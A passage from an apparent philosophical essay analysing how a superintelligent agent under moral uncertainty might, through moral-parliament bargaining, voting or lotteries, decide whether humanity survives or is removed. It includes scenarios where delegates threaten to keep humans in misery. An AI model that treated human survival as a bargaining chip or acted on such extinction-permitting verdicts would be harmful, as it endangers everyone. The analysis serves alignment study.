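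Ownership is still the best of the three ways to derive the disagreement point. Its result doesn't depend on how H's delegates would use resources they don't need, or on horrors nobody intends to bring about. It protects humans because providing for them takes few resources, which is the feature of their situation that should matter in a compromise. Its weakness is that someone has to decide, before the talks, what the agent owns and whether survival can be bought.

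The table compares all the disagreement points in the one-issue case. The last column shows the credence in H at which survival becomes certain.

| Disagreement point | W's score there | H's score there | Survival chance (p = 0.2, s = 0.01) | Credence needed for certain survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: humans die out, W gets everything | 1 | 0 | 0% | nothing short of 100% |
| Empty universe | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1% |
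| Status quo, with humans safe and the cosmos unused | 0 | 1 | 100% | anything above 0% |
| Random dictatorship, H would leave W the rest | 0.998 | 0.2 | 20% | nothing short of 100% |
| Random dictatorship, H would leave the cosmos untouched | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 9.6% |
| Worst-case point, all options | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| Worst-case point, Pareto frontier only | 0.99 | 0 | 20% | nothing short of 100% |
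| Proportional ownership, resources divisible, H's spare share unused | 0.8 | 1 | 100% | 1% |
| Proportional ownership, survival as a yes-or-no choice | 0.998 | 0.2 | 20% | nothing short of 100% |

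## Deciding which issues are bargained together

In most of the cases where humans had only a 20% chance of survival, their survival was the only issue on the agenda. H's and W's delegates wanted opposite outcomes, and neither side had anything else to offer. But a superintelligence would also have to decide what to do with every galaxy it could reach. If the delegates settle that question in the same negotiation, they can trade concessions on one issue for concessions on the other.

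### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has two decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million to local homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. Her credence is evenly split between total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In each cell, the first score is the utilitarian one:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
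|---|---|---|
| Fund work against extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

According to total utilitarianism, killing the one person is better by one point, and the choice of charity makes a difference of 19 points. Commonsense morality ranks the options the opposite way on both issues and gives the killing more weight than the choice of charity.

If Jenny settles each question separately, with the worst case as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is to toss a coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and each theory's expected score is 0. She has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and supporting the homeless, which is bad on both theories.

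If she treats the two questions as a single choice among four options, the Nash solution is to let the two die and fund the work against extinction. This option gives each theory its preferred outcome on the issue that matters more to it, and both score 9. The same option wins even if her credence isn't split evenly, as long as each theory has at least 5%.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the first approach "small-world" and the second "grand-world" modelling. Jenny's credences and scores are the same in both, so whether she might kill someone depends on which issues are bargained together.

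### Humans and the cosmos

The same thing can happen when the delegates decide about humanity. In this example, the credences are again 0.8 in W and 0.2 in H, and humans need 1% of the resources. According to H, it is also slightly better to leave the rest of the cosmos as it is. "Optimising" the cosmos means filling it with whatever minds produce the most wellbeing.

| | W's score | H's score |
|---|---|---|
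| Remove humans, optimise the cosmos | 100 | 0 |
| Keep humans, optimise the cosmos | 99 | 90 |
| Keep humans, leave the cosmos alone | 0 | 100 |
| Remove humans, leave the cosmos alone | 1 | 10 |

Under H, human survival matters nine times as much as the state of the cosmos. Under W, the cosmos matters 99 times as much as the resources humans use.

Suppose the delegates settle the issues separately, starting from either the worst-case point or random dictatorship. Each issue has only two options, so each theory gets its way with a probability equal to its credence. Humans have a 20% chance of surviving, and the cosmos has a 20% chance of being left alone. W's expected score is 100 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 99 = 80, and H's is 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 20.

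Both sides can improve on this by swapping their chances:

| Concession | Effect on W's score | Effect on H's score |
|---|---|---|
| W's delegates give up their 80% chance of removing humans | −0.8 | +72 |
| H's delegates give up their 20% chance of leaving the cosmos alone | +19.8 | −2 |
| Both | +19 | +70 |

The swap takes them from (80, 20) to (99, 90), where humans survive for certain and W gets everything humans don't need. This is also the Nash solution when the delegates bargain over both issues at once. Compared with random dictatorship, W gains 19 and H gains 70. Adding a 1% risk of extinction would raise W's gain by about 0.05% and lower H's by about 1.3%. Weighted by credence, the increase is 0.04% and the decrease is 0.26%, so the parliament rejects the change. A 1% chance of leaving the cosmos alone would be even worse, because it would cut W's gain by about 5% and raise H's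 by only 0.14%.

The worst-case point, (0, 0) here, leads to the same deal. The two disagreement points differ only in the credence in H needed to make survival certain, which is 1% from the worst-case point and about 9.5% from random dictatorship.

### Nothing to sell

H's delegates secured human survival by giving up an untouched cosmos, which they hardly wanted. The same trade would happen if the untouched cosmos accounted for only a millionth of H's score. H's delegates would still leave the cosmos alone if they won the random dictatorship, because even a slight preference is decisive when they have no competing one. W's delegates would therefore still agree to guarantee human survival to avoid that risk.

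If H's interest falls to exactly zero, and its delegates would let W have whatever humans don't need, the deal collapses and the survival chance falls back to 20%, as in the one-issue case. H's delegates could threaten to waste the cosmos if they won, but they have nothing to offer in exchange for survival, because they would let W have the cosmos anyway.

Adding issues to the agenda helps a theory only if the theory has some preference about them. This makes human survival depend on whether the theory that protects humans also has a slight preference about distant galaxies, which is absurd. The worst-case point has the same defect if its worst scores come only from the Pareto frontier.

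Kaczmarek and colleagues meet the same difficulty in their trolley case, where one representative only wants to raise the chance that you push the man and the other only wants to lower it. They sign no contract because there is no second issue to trade on. Under proportional ownership, humans avoid this problem when the resources are divisible, because H's representative already owns more than they need.

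### How large the gains can be

People with different values can make such deals too. Toby Ord calls this "moral trade", and Kaczmarek and colleagues use it as a model for what the representatives in one person's moral parliament might do. Tomasik quotes an earlier proposal of Ord's, from 2008, that charities for and against gun control should take the money they spend cancelling each other out and give some of it to a cause both sides support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that does this, and suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness or that donors may partly want to show which side they are on. Delegates in an imaginary parliament have neither problem, provided the agent knows the facts.

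In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of controlling the future, so each has an expected score of 50 out of 100. They could instead agree to remove the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects, and keep some of everything to preserve diversity. If both sides consider this 60% as good as victory, each gets 60 for certain. The deal works because their aims overlap in places, and no deal could benefit both sides if their aims were exact opposites.

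Some theories might prefer to gamble anyway. Tomasik imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, so it would rather take a 50% chance of getting all of it. If W valued resources this way, it would still accept the deal with H, because giving up 1% of the resources would leave it with about 98% of the value, which is better than an 80% chance of all of it.

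Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out a limit on such trades. If two parties with half the resources each agree on a future that is almost perfect for both, each only doubles what it would have had alone. More generally, a party that starts with a fraction p of its maximum score can multiply that score by at most 1/p, which is 1.25 for W and 5 for H. In the two-issue case, H's score rises from 20 to 90, or 4.5 times, which is most of the possible gain.

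With many parties, the gains can be much larger if they share a minor aim. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. They all value happy civilisations a little, but each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much. Alone, each would fill their galaxy with simulations. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so the outcome is a thousand times better for each of them. Forethought calls such a shared aim a moral public good.

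Theories in a moral parliament could gain by pooling their resources behind a shared aim, even if none of them ranks it first. Suppose that 100 theories each have 1% credence and 1% of the resources, and that on every theory a galaxy of flourishing people is worth a twentieth as much as a galaxy devoted to its own favourite project. If all the resources went to flourishing people, each theory would get five times as much value, by its own standards, as it would from using its share on its favourite project. If there were only two theories, each with half the resources, both would gain from pooling only if the shared aim was worth more than half as much to each as its favourite project.

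Among real people, such agreements are fragile because each person would prefer that everyone else contributed. Forethought finds this problem surprisingly hard to solve even with very advanced technology, and expects that solving it may require a government with the power to tax. The problem is easier in a single agent's parliament because the Nash solution selects the whole package at once, with each delegate acting alone as the alternative, so no delegate can stay out and still benefit.

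Whether this would help humans depends on which aims the theories share. Flourishing people are only one possible shared aim, and happy civilisations needn't contain any humans. Forethought also warns that widely shared aims could be worthless or bad, citing sadism and nothingness as examples.

### Deals that take time

Delegates can also trade one decision now for another later. Plant considers someone with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it is fine. If tonight's dinner were the only decision, the larger party could insist on meat. But its delegates hardly care about dinner, so they might agree to salad if the person does more charity work later.

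In another of Plant's cases, a student has 40% credence that reducing existential risk matters most and 60% that reducing poverty does. If the student decided on donations and career separately, they would split each 60 to 40, and hardly anyone succeeds in two half-careers. Deciding on both together lets them specialise in one field and give much more of their money to the other.

In a 2014 LessWrong post, Wei Dai extended the idea of trade by letting delegates trade across possible universes. It once seemed possible that our universe could support unlimited computation, but current cosmology suggests a finite limit. Before anyone knew which was true, a total utilitarian would gladly have promised an egoist everything in the limited universe in return for a much smaller concession in the unlimited one, where far more was at stake. Delegates in a moral parliament would have made the same deal,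 so on this argument, a person who now believes the universe is limited should act as if the utilitarian delegates had traded away nearly all their influence here. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai allows that a total utilitarian may reject the argument.

Such a trade could protect humans when resources are scarce. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be able to reach 1 unit of resources or 1,000. Humans need half a unit, and H's representative owns a fifth of the total, which is 200 units in the large cosmos but only 0.2 in the small one. It could offer W's representative 150 units of the large cosmos for 0.3 units of the small one. Humans would then have at least the half unit they need in either cosmos, and W's representative would give up 0.15 units on average and gain 75.

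Then the agent discovers that the cosmos is small. W's representative owes 0.3 units and has received nothing, because the large cosmos doesn't exist. Lloyd thinks that neither outdated evidence nor outdated credences should govern what a person does now. On his rule, the representatives are bound by the contracts they would have made if the agent had always known what it knows now. W's representative would never have paid for galaxies that don't exist, so the deal is void. But this rule cancels insurance as soon as someone needs to claim on it, so representatives who knew the rule would see no point in insuring each other, and both sides would lose something they wanted.

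Changes in credence raise the same problem and are more dangerous for humans. Suppose the agent makes the two-issue deal, optimises the cosmos, and later becomes more confident in W, so that its credence in H falls from 20% to 0.1%. If it recalculates the deal from the worst-case point with its new credences, humans have only a 10% chance of survival, even though H's delegates have already given up the cosmos.

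One such dip would be enough, because extinction is permanent. If the chance of a dip were one in a thousand per century, there would be a 63% chance of at least one within 100,000 years. H's delegates should therefore insist that the agent take an irreversible step early on, such as giving up its power over the humans' preserve.

A permanent deal has its own drawback, since the agent might later learn something important, such as that human lives are much worse than they seem. The delegates could agree in advance on what to do in each case, but they would disagree about how likely each case was, because each delegate is certain of its own theory and expects new evidence to support it. They wouldn't even agree on whether the agent should study more ethics, as Plant notes, because a change in credence moves resources from one delegate to another.

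Distance makes lasting deals even harder. Tomasik estimates that one round of negotiations across our supercluster of galaxies would take about 110 million years, and he doubts that distant AI systems would keep the same goals for billions of years. He concludes that the best time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. That is also when the agent would most need the resources humans are using.

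### Voting budgets in a toy world

Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021) tested what happens when moral theories have to spread their influence over several decisions. Simple AI agents were trained by trial and reward on trolley problems in a small grid world. In the main method, Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes, and the agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. The theories vote against each other, each trying to get the most out of its budget, and make no deals, so this is not the Nash bargaining solution despite the name.

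With a single trolley problem, neither theory had a reason to save votes, so both used all of them and the theory with the higher credence always won, whether the trolley was heading for two people or many more. The stakes mattered when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing how many people would be in danger in the second. If few people were in danger in the first, a theory could save votes for the second.

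Nash voting still had trouble finding compromises. In one version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man onto the tracks, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. Utilitarianism favoured pushing the man, deontology favoured doing nothing, and both ranked diverting the trolley second. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting chose to divert the trolley only when the theories had trained without knowing which opponent they would face, and even then only sometimes.

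Ecoffet and Lehman also tried variance voting, which gives every theory's scores the same spread. It found the compromise easily and took account of the stakes even in a single decision. But adding a "doomsday" button that neither theory recommended pressing changed the agent's choice in the trolley problem, much as the rat study changed Abdullah's choice of grant.

A voting budget works without anyone knowing all the issues in advance, but it would not save humans in the two-issue case. H's delegates have a fifth of the votes and W's have four-fifths, so W's delegates can win both issues by casting slightly more than a fifth of all votes on each, and still have nearly half of their own votes left. They could also win on three issues. With four, they would have to leave one undefended, and they would lose least by giving up human survival. Saving votes therefore protects a minority only when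 there are enough decisions, whereas bargaining protects H's delegates even when there are only two.

These environments were very simple, and Ecoffet and Lehman called for tests in more realistic ones. Kaczmarek and colleagues returned to the problem of scope in 2025, using philosophical argument rather than experiments.

### What belongs on the agenda

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judged bargaining inferior for two main reasons, one of which was that its results depend on the agenda. They regard the largest possible agenda, which covers everything a person will ever decide, as the most fundamental, but nobody can use it in practice. A usable method should therefore give roughly the same answer for a wide range of smaller agendas. The Nash solution doesn't, and choosing any particular smaller agenda seems arbitrary to them.

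Separate bargaining is also arbitrary because someone has to decide what counts as one issue. If the agent holds a separate lottery for each of ten regions instead of one for the whole world, the chance that people survive somewhere rises from 20% to 89%. Separate lotteries for parcels of resources have the same effect. Bargaining over complete plans avoids this problem because the possible plans are the same however one divides the issues.

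Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as every theory treats the issues as independent. That is true if the theories' scales are fixed in advance, but Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the problem returns if one has to create a common scale by giving all theories the same spread of scores. In the two-issue case, for example, if each issue has its own scale from 0 to 1, the theory with the larger credence decides both, and the agent removes humans and optimises the cosmos. If the four combinations share a single scale, keeping humans and optimising the cosmos scores 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 90 = 97.2, against 80 for removing them. So when the issues are separate, this version of maximising expected choiceworthiness is worse for humans than the Nash solution, since it gives them no chance of being kept.

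Kaczmarek and colleagues also argue that the choice of agenda need not be arbitrary. A theory of moral uncertainty is meant to help someone decide what to do, so the options should be the plans that person can decide on now. They call this view "decisionism". Jenny can easily decide on two actions together, so she should bargain over both at once, and as a result let the two die and fund the work against extinction. Her agenda needn't cover the rest of her life, because she can't decide now on everything she will do in it.

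This answer is sensible for people, but a superintelligence might be able to settle its entire policy at once. Decisionism would then imply using something close to the largest agenda. That would help humans in the two-issue case, where they are safe only if the delegates bargain over both issues together.

However, the verdict then depends on how well the agent can plan. A system that could handle only one question at a time would leave humans with a 20% chance of survival. A more capable successor with the same credences and values would be certain to spare them, but by then they might already be dead. An agent that expects to become better at planning therefore has a strong reason to postpone anything irreversible, although W's delegates would object to the delay.

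It is also unclear how much even a superintelligence can decide now. It may be able to write a plan for the next billion years, but if its credences will change and it will then follow the new ones, it hasn't decided the later parts. Decisionism gives it the largest agenda only if it can bind itself. Otherwise, H's delegates would be trading for promises that the agent might not keep.

### Whether protections should be for sale

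Joint bargaining saves humans in the two-issue case by letting H's delegates trade for human survival. One may object that nobody should have to trade for their own survival. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that pushing the man in the trolley case is wrong because he hasn't waived his right against bodily harm. Normally, only the person whom such a right protects can waive it. H's delegates represent a moral theory, and no human being has authorised them to give up anyone's rights.

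H's delegates might trade away Earth and everyone on it if they represented a different version of H, one that counts all humans equally, whether or not they exist yet, and treats every galaxy settled by humans as equally good. Suppose that taking Earth apart immediately would let the agent begin its expansion 50 years sooner. The reachable universe loses about three galaxies a year, so W's delegates could offer 100 galaxies for new human settlers in exchange for Earth and its people, and still gain galaxies overall. The delegates for this version of H would accept, even though everyone now alive would die, because 100 galaxies could hold vastly more people than one planet.

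Joint bargaining favours whatever each theory values most, which may not be the people who already exist. The original H would reject the offer because it places value on existing humans staying alive. But an uncertain agent would probably have some credence in both versions of H.

The obvious remedy is to forbid trade in the right to life, but its effect depends on what happens to the right instead. In the two-issue case, these are the possibilities if the delegates settle the fate of the cosmos by lottery whenever they can't trade:

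| Treatment of human survival | Survival chance | W's score | H's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates may trade it | 100% | 99 | 90 |
| No trade, separate lottery | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| No trade, guaranteed in advance | 100% | 79.2 | 92 |

A ban on trade without a guarantee is the worst arrangement for humans because it removes their delegates' only way of protecting them. A ban with a guarantee leaves H just two points better off than free trade does, and W almost 20 points worse off. Most of W's loss comes from the lottery over the cosmos, not the guarantee, so W might lose much less if the delegates could also divide the cosmos or trade over other issues.

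A less rigid rule would let delegates trade protections only for other protections. Tomasik cites research on "sacred values", which people refuse to give up for money and often defend more fiercely when someone offers to pay. People are more willing to make concessions in return for something else they hold sacred. H's delegates might, for example, agree to move everyone to another planet in exchange for permanent self-government, but not for any number of galaxies. This rule would prevent them from selling Earth's population but leave some room for compromise. H's delegates could still agree to the move without asking the people concerned, so a right that only its holder can waive would have to stay off the agenda.

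## Reading a verdict that gives humanity only a chance

When delegates decide human survival as a separate issue, several disagreement points lead to the verdict that humans should survive with a probability of 0.2. Bargaining over more issues at once can lead to certain survival instead, but the agent may not be able to plan that widely. If it can't, it has to act on the 0.2 verdict, either by holding a lottery with those odds or by converting the probability into a definite yes or no.

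### Holding the lottery

The lottery gives each theory what its delegates bargained for. In proportional chances voting, which Newberry and Ord favour, the voting rule is itself a lottery, and each option's chance of winning is its share of the votes. Delegates may trade votes or propose new options before they vote. If the delegates for W and H find no compromise, 80 vote to remove humans and 20 vote to keep them.

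Newberry and Ord point out that a lottery might select an option almost everyone shunned, and that even if the lottery seemed fair beforehand, it may look much less appealing after the draw. In the trolley case, Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that you have 10% credence in a theory that tells you to push the man. A lottery would give you a 10% chance of having to kill him while 90% sure that doing so was wrong. One of the three philosophers finds randomising plausible here, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

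The draw saves human lives only if H wins, which is the less likely result. The agent would then be acting on a theory it considers only 20% likely, but W would lose just 1% of the resources, whereas H would lose everything if W won. The objection to acting on an unlikely theory is therefore weakest here.

The draw would also have to be final. An agent that consulted its parliament every year with the same credences would hold a new lottery each time, and humans would have a 0.8% chance of surviving three.

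### Acting on the majority

Newberry and Ord avoid unlucky draws by borrowing a pretence from Bostrom's sketch. Delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice, but because these delegates are imaginary, we can assume they don't.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reach a similar result in the second version of their method for choices that can't be split. If the representatives agree on a definite plan, the person follows it. If they agree on a lottery, the person takes the option with the highest probability, choosing freely if there is a tie. They argue that a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a concrete plan of action, and that the version in which the person follows the lottery doesn't. This isn't very convincing, since holding a lottery and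 acting on the result is a plan anyone could follow. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open which version is better.

Both methods turn a 20% chance of survival into certain extinction. Under Newberry and Ord's rule, removing humans wins by 80 votes to 20. The second version of Kaczmarek and colleagues' method picks the most likely result, which is extinction, at 80%. Both methods lead to extinction at any credence in H below 50%. Above 50%, they are better for humans than the lottery. At 60% credence, for example, they guarantee survival, while the lottery would leave a 40% chance of extinction. But whenever two theories fail to compromise, the agent just follows the more likely one.

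The pretence can also make the weaker side miss out on a deal. Suppose W's delegates offer a small sanctuary that takes 0.18% of the resources and scores 0.15 under H. If H's delegates accept, W gets 0.9982, slightly more than the 0.998 it expects from a lottery. H's delegates refuse because they expect 0.2 from the lottery. The agent then counts the votes instead of holding a lottery, and humans get nothing. If both sides had known the real rule, H's delegates would have accepted the offer, but W's delegates would not have made it.

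Delegates may also propose new options, so one of them could propose sparing humans with a probability of 20%. Both sides would consider this exactly as good as the vote they think they are holding, so neither would have a reason to support or oppose it. If they all happened to vote for it, the majority step would leave the lottery in place, and humanity's chance of survival would depend on a choice that the delegates thought made no difference.

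### Wording the motion

Majority decisions also depend on the question. Suppose that H has 35% credence and that two welfare-maximising theories share the rest. One wants simple pleasure everywhere and has 33%, and the other wants rich and varied minds and has 32%. The delegates are considering three complete plans and make no deals:

| | H (35) | Simple pleasure (33) | Rich minds (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
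| Keep humans, simple pleasure elsewhere | best | second | worst |
| Remove humans, simple pleasure everywhere | worst | best | second |
| Remove humans, rich minds everywhere | second | worst | best |

H's delegates would rather have rich minds than simple pleasure as humanity's successors. The delegates for simple pleasure lose only 1% of the cosmos if humans stay, so they prefer letting humans stay to a cosmos of rich minds.

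With the same credences and rankings, keeping humans wins with 35 votes against 33 and 32 if the delegates vote on complete plans, but loses by 35 votes to 65 if they vote only on whether to keep humans. Under proportional chances voting without the majority step, humans would have a 35% chance either way.

Dividing a theory into versions doesn't change a parliament's decision as long as the versions agree about the choice. Here the two welfare theories agree that humans should be replaced but disagree about what should replace them, so a vote on complete plans divides their support. Their delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, so they see no need to unite behind one plan to stop H from winning. H could lose in the same way if its delegates split 18 to 17 over where to put the preserve, because the plan for simple pleasure everywhere would then win with 33 votes.

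Participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested several repairs for split votes, but the repairs disagree about what should happen to humans:

| Voting method | Votes | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to "keep humans?" | 35 to 65 | die out |
| Approval voting, with each delegate approving two plans | 68 for keeping humans, 67 for rich minds, 65 for simple pleasure everywhere | survive |
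| Elimination runoff, dropping the plan with the fewest votes | 35 to 65 after rich minds drop out | die out |

Comparing the plans in pairs doesn't produce an overall winner either. Simple pleasure everywhere beats keeping humans by 65 to 35, rich minds beat simple pleasure everywhere by 67 to 33, and keeping humans beats rich minds by 68 to 32. Newberry and Ord consider such cycles a major theoretical defect of moral parliaments. When the delegates vote on two plans and then vote between the winner and the third, humans survive only if the first vote is between the two plans that remove them.

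Newberry and Ord would set motions by common sense, which gives no clear answer here because "keep humans?" and "which plan?" are both sensible questions. Kaczmarek and colleagues count options as separate when they differ in value. By that test there are three plans, the most likely is to keep humans, and humans survive. But if some theory valued two sites for a preserve differently, the test would count them as separate options too, which could reverse the result.

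### Splitting the pot or gambling it

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the Nash bargaining solution can rank a lottery equally with a real compromise. Suppose James, the donor choosing between fighting poverty and helping animals, has 20% credence in the theory that favours fighting poverty, and each theory's score rises linearly with its share of the money. Giving 20% of the budget to fighting poverty scores 0.2 on that theory and 0.8 on the other. A lottery with a 20% chance that all the money goes to fighting poverty has the same expected scores. The products are therefore the same, so the Nash solution ranks the two options equally. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that people who want to split their donations are not generally just as happy to toss a weighted coin.

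The indifference arises because each theory averages over the possible results before the parliament multiplies the gains. In another of their examples, two theories with equal credence choose between two acts. The first act always gives the first theory 2 and the second theory 1. The second act gives one theory 2 and the other 1, with each theory equally likely to get the 2. If both theories would get 0 without a deal, the Nash product is about 1.41 for the first act and 1.5 for the second. The Nash solution therefore favours the second act, even though both acts always leave one theory with 2 and the other with 1.

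Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a defence of randomising. If a thousand donors like James each held a lottery, about 200 would give everything to fighting poverty, so the total given to that cause would be close to what it would have been if they had all split their donations. They reply that this uses an answer to moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. The defence doesn't apply to humanity anyway, because there is only one human species and the lottery would be held only once.

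The difference is easiest to see if H counts every year of human civilisation equally. Suppose a preserve could last five billion years. A guaranteed billion years scores 0.2, and so does a 20% chance of the full five billion. If W's loss is proportional to the time that humans use the resources, the two options are also equal under the Nash solution. But with the guarantee, human civilisation would certainly last a billion years, and the agent would have that long to discover whether it had made a mistake.

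That time could be valuable even if it didn't change the overall chance of survival. Suppose the agent has 20% credence in H and expects further study to raise it to 80% with a probability of one in four, and otherwise to lower it to zero. A lottery gives humans a 20% chance of survival whether the agent holds it today or after the study, since a quarter of 80% is 20%. But holding it today carries a 20% risk of destroying humanity when further study would have made the agent 80% confident in H. Waiting cuts that risk to 5%. Under majority rule, waiting also raises the chance of survival from zero to 25%.

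James can correct an unlucky draw with next year's donations, but an agent can't correct one that led it to remove humanity. It should therefore prefer a guaranteed share for humanity to a gamble of equal expected value. The scores reflect this difference only if the theories themselves account for it.

### A rule with no benefit from randomising

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024) offers a solution that never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible results. Suppose an arbitrator has to give an indivisible object to one of two people. The Nash solution is to toss a coin. Under standard decision theory, the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two results, so it can't be higher than both. An arbitrator who strictly prefers the toss to either result is therefore not choosing rationally by that standard. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the same problem.

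Peitler turns the point into a condition that any option among the best when lotteries are unavailable must still be among the best when they are available. A second condition requires that any lottery between two best options is also among the best. Peitler combines these with efficiency, symmetry, indifference to scale and a weaker form of Nash's fourth condition, under which removing an unchosen option makes no difference as long as every party's best possible result stays the same. Only one rule meets all these conditions. It measures each party's gain over the disagreement point as a fraction of the largest gain that party could make, and chooses the option with the highest total of these fractions.

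A moral parliament needs unequal weights. Peitler allows them by replacing symmetry with two further conditions, but these don't determine the weights, so using credences is an added assumption. With credences as weights, the rule amounts to maximising expected choiceworthiness on a scale where each theory's value is 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its best acceptable option.

In the one-issue case, this scale depends on the disagreement point. If that point is an empty universe, W loses only 1% of its range by sparing humans, so humans are certain to survive at 20% credence in H. If it is the worst case on the Pareto frontier, the 1% that humans need is W's whole range, and humans die out.

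| Disagreement point | Credence in H | Survival chance, Nash solution | Survival chance, Peitler's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 0.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Empty universe | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Worst case on the Pareto frontier | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Worst case on the Pareto frontier | 50% | 50% | any, because all options tie |
| Worst case on the Pareto frontier | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Random dictatorship, H would leave W the rest | 20% | 20% | no answer |

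In the last row, neither theory can gain anything over a breakdown, so there is no largest gain to measure fractions against. Because Peitler's framework excludes such cases, the rule can't remove this lottery.

Where Peitler's rule applies, it removes the lottery but does not make humans safer in general. It also gives up much of what made bargaining attractive. If every galaxy counts equally under H and both theories would get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives humans 20% of the resources, while Peitler's rule gives them none. Under Peitler's rule, James would likewise give everything to the charity favoured by his likelier theory.

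Some people may still think a coin toss is fairer, but Peitler thinks fairness requires equal consideration, not equal chances, and notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. People may also care about how an arbitrator reaches a decision, and a loser may feel better after a public toss than after a direct ruling. Peitler sets this aside by asking us to imagine that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. A toss is also a natural way to break ties, and the rule allows this.

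These points are stronger for moral theories than for people, since a theory can't resent losing. The comparison with arbitration is weaker, because a company usually survives losing a case. Peitler also grants that a coin toss stops a biased arbitrator from favouring one side, but assumes there is no such bias. An agent's credences could easily be wrong by a few percentage points, through bias or accident. If the disagreement point is the worst case on the frontier, lowering the credence in H from 51% to 49% changes the result of Peitler's rule from certain survival to certain extinction. With a lottery, the same error would lower humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points.

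## Guarding against delegates who make threats

Under random dictatorship, delegates who won the draw would do whatever is best according to their theory. But they may get a better deal by vowing beforehand to do something else. If W's delegates vow to keep humans alive in misery if they win, a breakdown in bargaining becomes worse for H's delegates, who will concede more to avoid it. This is the kind of blackmail that Bostrom wanted to rule out but couldn't fully define.

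### Choosing what to threaten

Nash's 1950 bargaining solution took the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to parties who can make threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the model as a game in two stages. First, each party commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two commitments together fix the disagreement point. Then the parties get the Nash solution measured from that point. Both know this in advance, so each chooses the commitment that will get it the best deal. The deal always lies on the Pareto frontier, so a party that gains from a better threat makes the other worse off.

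*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, gives a simple case. Suppose you acquire a way of hurting someone that you have no wish to use, and your victim would pay $1,000 to avoid it. If the victim pays you x dollars, you gain x and the victim gains 1,000 − x compared with a breakdown in bargaining. The product of these gains is largest when x is $500, so a rule that maximizes the product gives you $500 for not doing something you never wanted to do. Diffractor objects that such rules reward everyone for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other, even if nobody ever uses them.

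A threat can benefit the party that makes it even if carrying it out would hurt that party. In an example of Treutlein's, two parties score 3 each if both do what is best for themselves. With those scores as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives each of them 4. But the second party can commit to an action that, if they fail to agree, would lower its own score to 2 and the first party's to −3. The solution then gives the second party 4.75 and the first 2.5, which is less than the 3 the first would have had with no threats and no agreement.

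Once the talks have failed, though, the second party would rather not carry out its threat. Nash wrote that carrying out a threat will generally "not be something A [the party making the threat] would want to do". *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) explains that the model therefore needs an umpire who forces the parties to carry out their threats.

Threats can also work without such an umpire. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that enforcement is much less of a problem in repeated games. They study parties who affect each other in every round while they negotiate, and who can sign binding contracts. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan. Either party can then secure almost what Nash's model would give it by demanding that amount and carrying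 out its threat every round until the other gives in. But imaginary delegates don't suffer through rounds of waiting. The only umpire in a moral parliament is the agent that runs it, so threats affect the verdict only if the agent counts them.

### Threats for and against humans

If it does count them, humans can benefit. In the one-issue case, the chance of survival depended on what H's delegates would do with the spare resources if they won the draw. In Nash's model, the delegates choose whatever gets them the best deal. A promise to waste slightly more than a fifth of the spare resources is enough to make survival certain, and H loses nothing by making this promise.

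W's delegates can use the same method against humans. In the two-issue case, optimising the cosmos scores 100 under W and 0 under H if humans are removed, and 99 under W and 90 under H if they are kept. Suppose W's delegates, if they won the draw, would optimise the cosmos and keep humans alive in a condition that scores −K under H. A few billion miserable people hardly affect W's total, so assume W's score stays at 100. At the disagreement point, W's expected score is still 80, but H's falls from 20 to 20 − 0.8K.

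Compared with a breakdown, certain survival is now 19 points better for W and 70 + 0.8K points better for H. Cutting the survival chance by one percentage point would raise W's gain by 0.01 and lower H's by 0.9. Weighted by credence, the two changes balance when

0.8 × 0.01/19 = 0.2 × 0.9/(70 + 0.8K)

which gives K ≈ 447. Above that, the survival chance is (376 − 0.64K)/90 until it reaches zero:

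| K | H's score at the disagreement point | Survival chance | W's score after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 99 |
| 447 | −338 | 100% | 99 |
| 500 | −380 | 62% | 99.4 |
| 550 | −420 | 27% | 99.7 |
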